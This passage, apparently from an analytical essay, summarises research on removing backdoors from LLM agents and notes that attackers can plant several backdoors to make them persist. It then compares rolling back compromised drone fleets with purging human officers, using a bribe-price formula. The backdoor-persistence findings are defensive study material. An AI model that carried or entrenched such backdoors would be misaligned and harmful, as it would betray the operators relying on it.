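Methods for removing backdoors have improved too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger the owner does not know. The owner adds a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to it. Adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56 percent of 115 experiments, and the further training erased it in almost all the others.

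An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had between two and four, adding the owner's backdoor erased only about 36 percent of them, though further training again removed most of the rest. Some repaired models also kept internal traces of the original trigger after it stopped working. All these experiments used one model with eight billion parameters, and the planted backdoors were not designed to resist removal. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary clean training substantially weakens backdoors, but an attacker can make them last longer.

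### When the whole fleet is off

A purge removes some enforcers for a long time, while a repair may remove all the machines for a short time. If the force in the loyalty-test example suspends its 590 accused officers for 90 days, it loses about 53,000 days of work, but 94 percent of its officers remain on duty. Grounding a fleet of 10,000 drones for five days loses about the same amount of work, 50,000 days, but leaves the government with no drones during that time.

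An outsider may therefore gain more from the repair than from the original attack. On the eve of an invasion, a hacker with a little access, or only a convincing rumour, could try to provoke a shutdown like that of the German army's drones. Outsiders can provoke purges in the same way. Billingslea, for example, posted a photograph to try to make Maduro distrust his pilot.

The government could leave suspect machines running. This may be reasonable if they only leak information, because the government can use them to feed the outsider false reports, as a spy-catcher does with a known informer, but it is much riskier if the machines are armed. If the government has several independent fleets, it can ground the suspect one and keep the others working. It can also keep some human guards as a backup, but they will be useful only if they still train for the work.

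A state loses less skill by rolling back machines than by purging people. A rollback may erase months of improvements, but engineers can restore them and copy the result to every machine, whereas an experienced commander takes decades to replace. But if a government responds to a backdoor by arresting the maker's engineers who understand the system, it may have nobody left to repair it.

### Investigation and deterrence

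Engineers can copy a suspect model and test the copy thousands of times while the original keeps working, so an outsider watching the original sees no change. A suspected officer may notice that he is under investigation, destroy evidence and flee. Investigators can watch him secretly, but if they test him by offering a bribe, they cannot erase his memory of the offer afterwards.

A purge can deter other officers from accepting bribes, but a rollback deters no one, because the machine did not choose to be compromised and the hacker may be safe abroad. The rollback does remove the hacker's access, and he may need a new flaw to get back in. To deter the next attempt, the government has to punish a person, such as the engineer who sold the key.

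Punishing the wrong people weakens deterrence. The formula for the Afghan officer assumes that he will certainly receive *F*, the punishment for switching sides, if the government survives. Suppose instead that the government punishes a traitor with probability *r* and a loyal officer with probability *q*. The bribe he needs is then

(1 − *p*)(*w* + (*r* − *q*)*F*) − *pD*

With the invented values from earlier and *p* = 0.1, an accurate purge (*r* = 0.95, *q* = 0.05) leaves his price at $1,500. If the government punishes 30 percent of officers at random, *r* and *q* are equal and the punishment cancels out of the formula. His price falls to −$120, so he would leave without a bribe, even though he thinks the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving.
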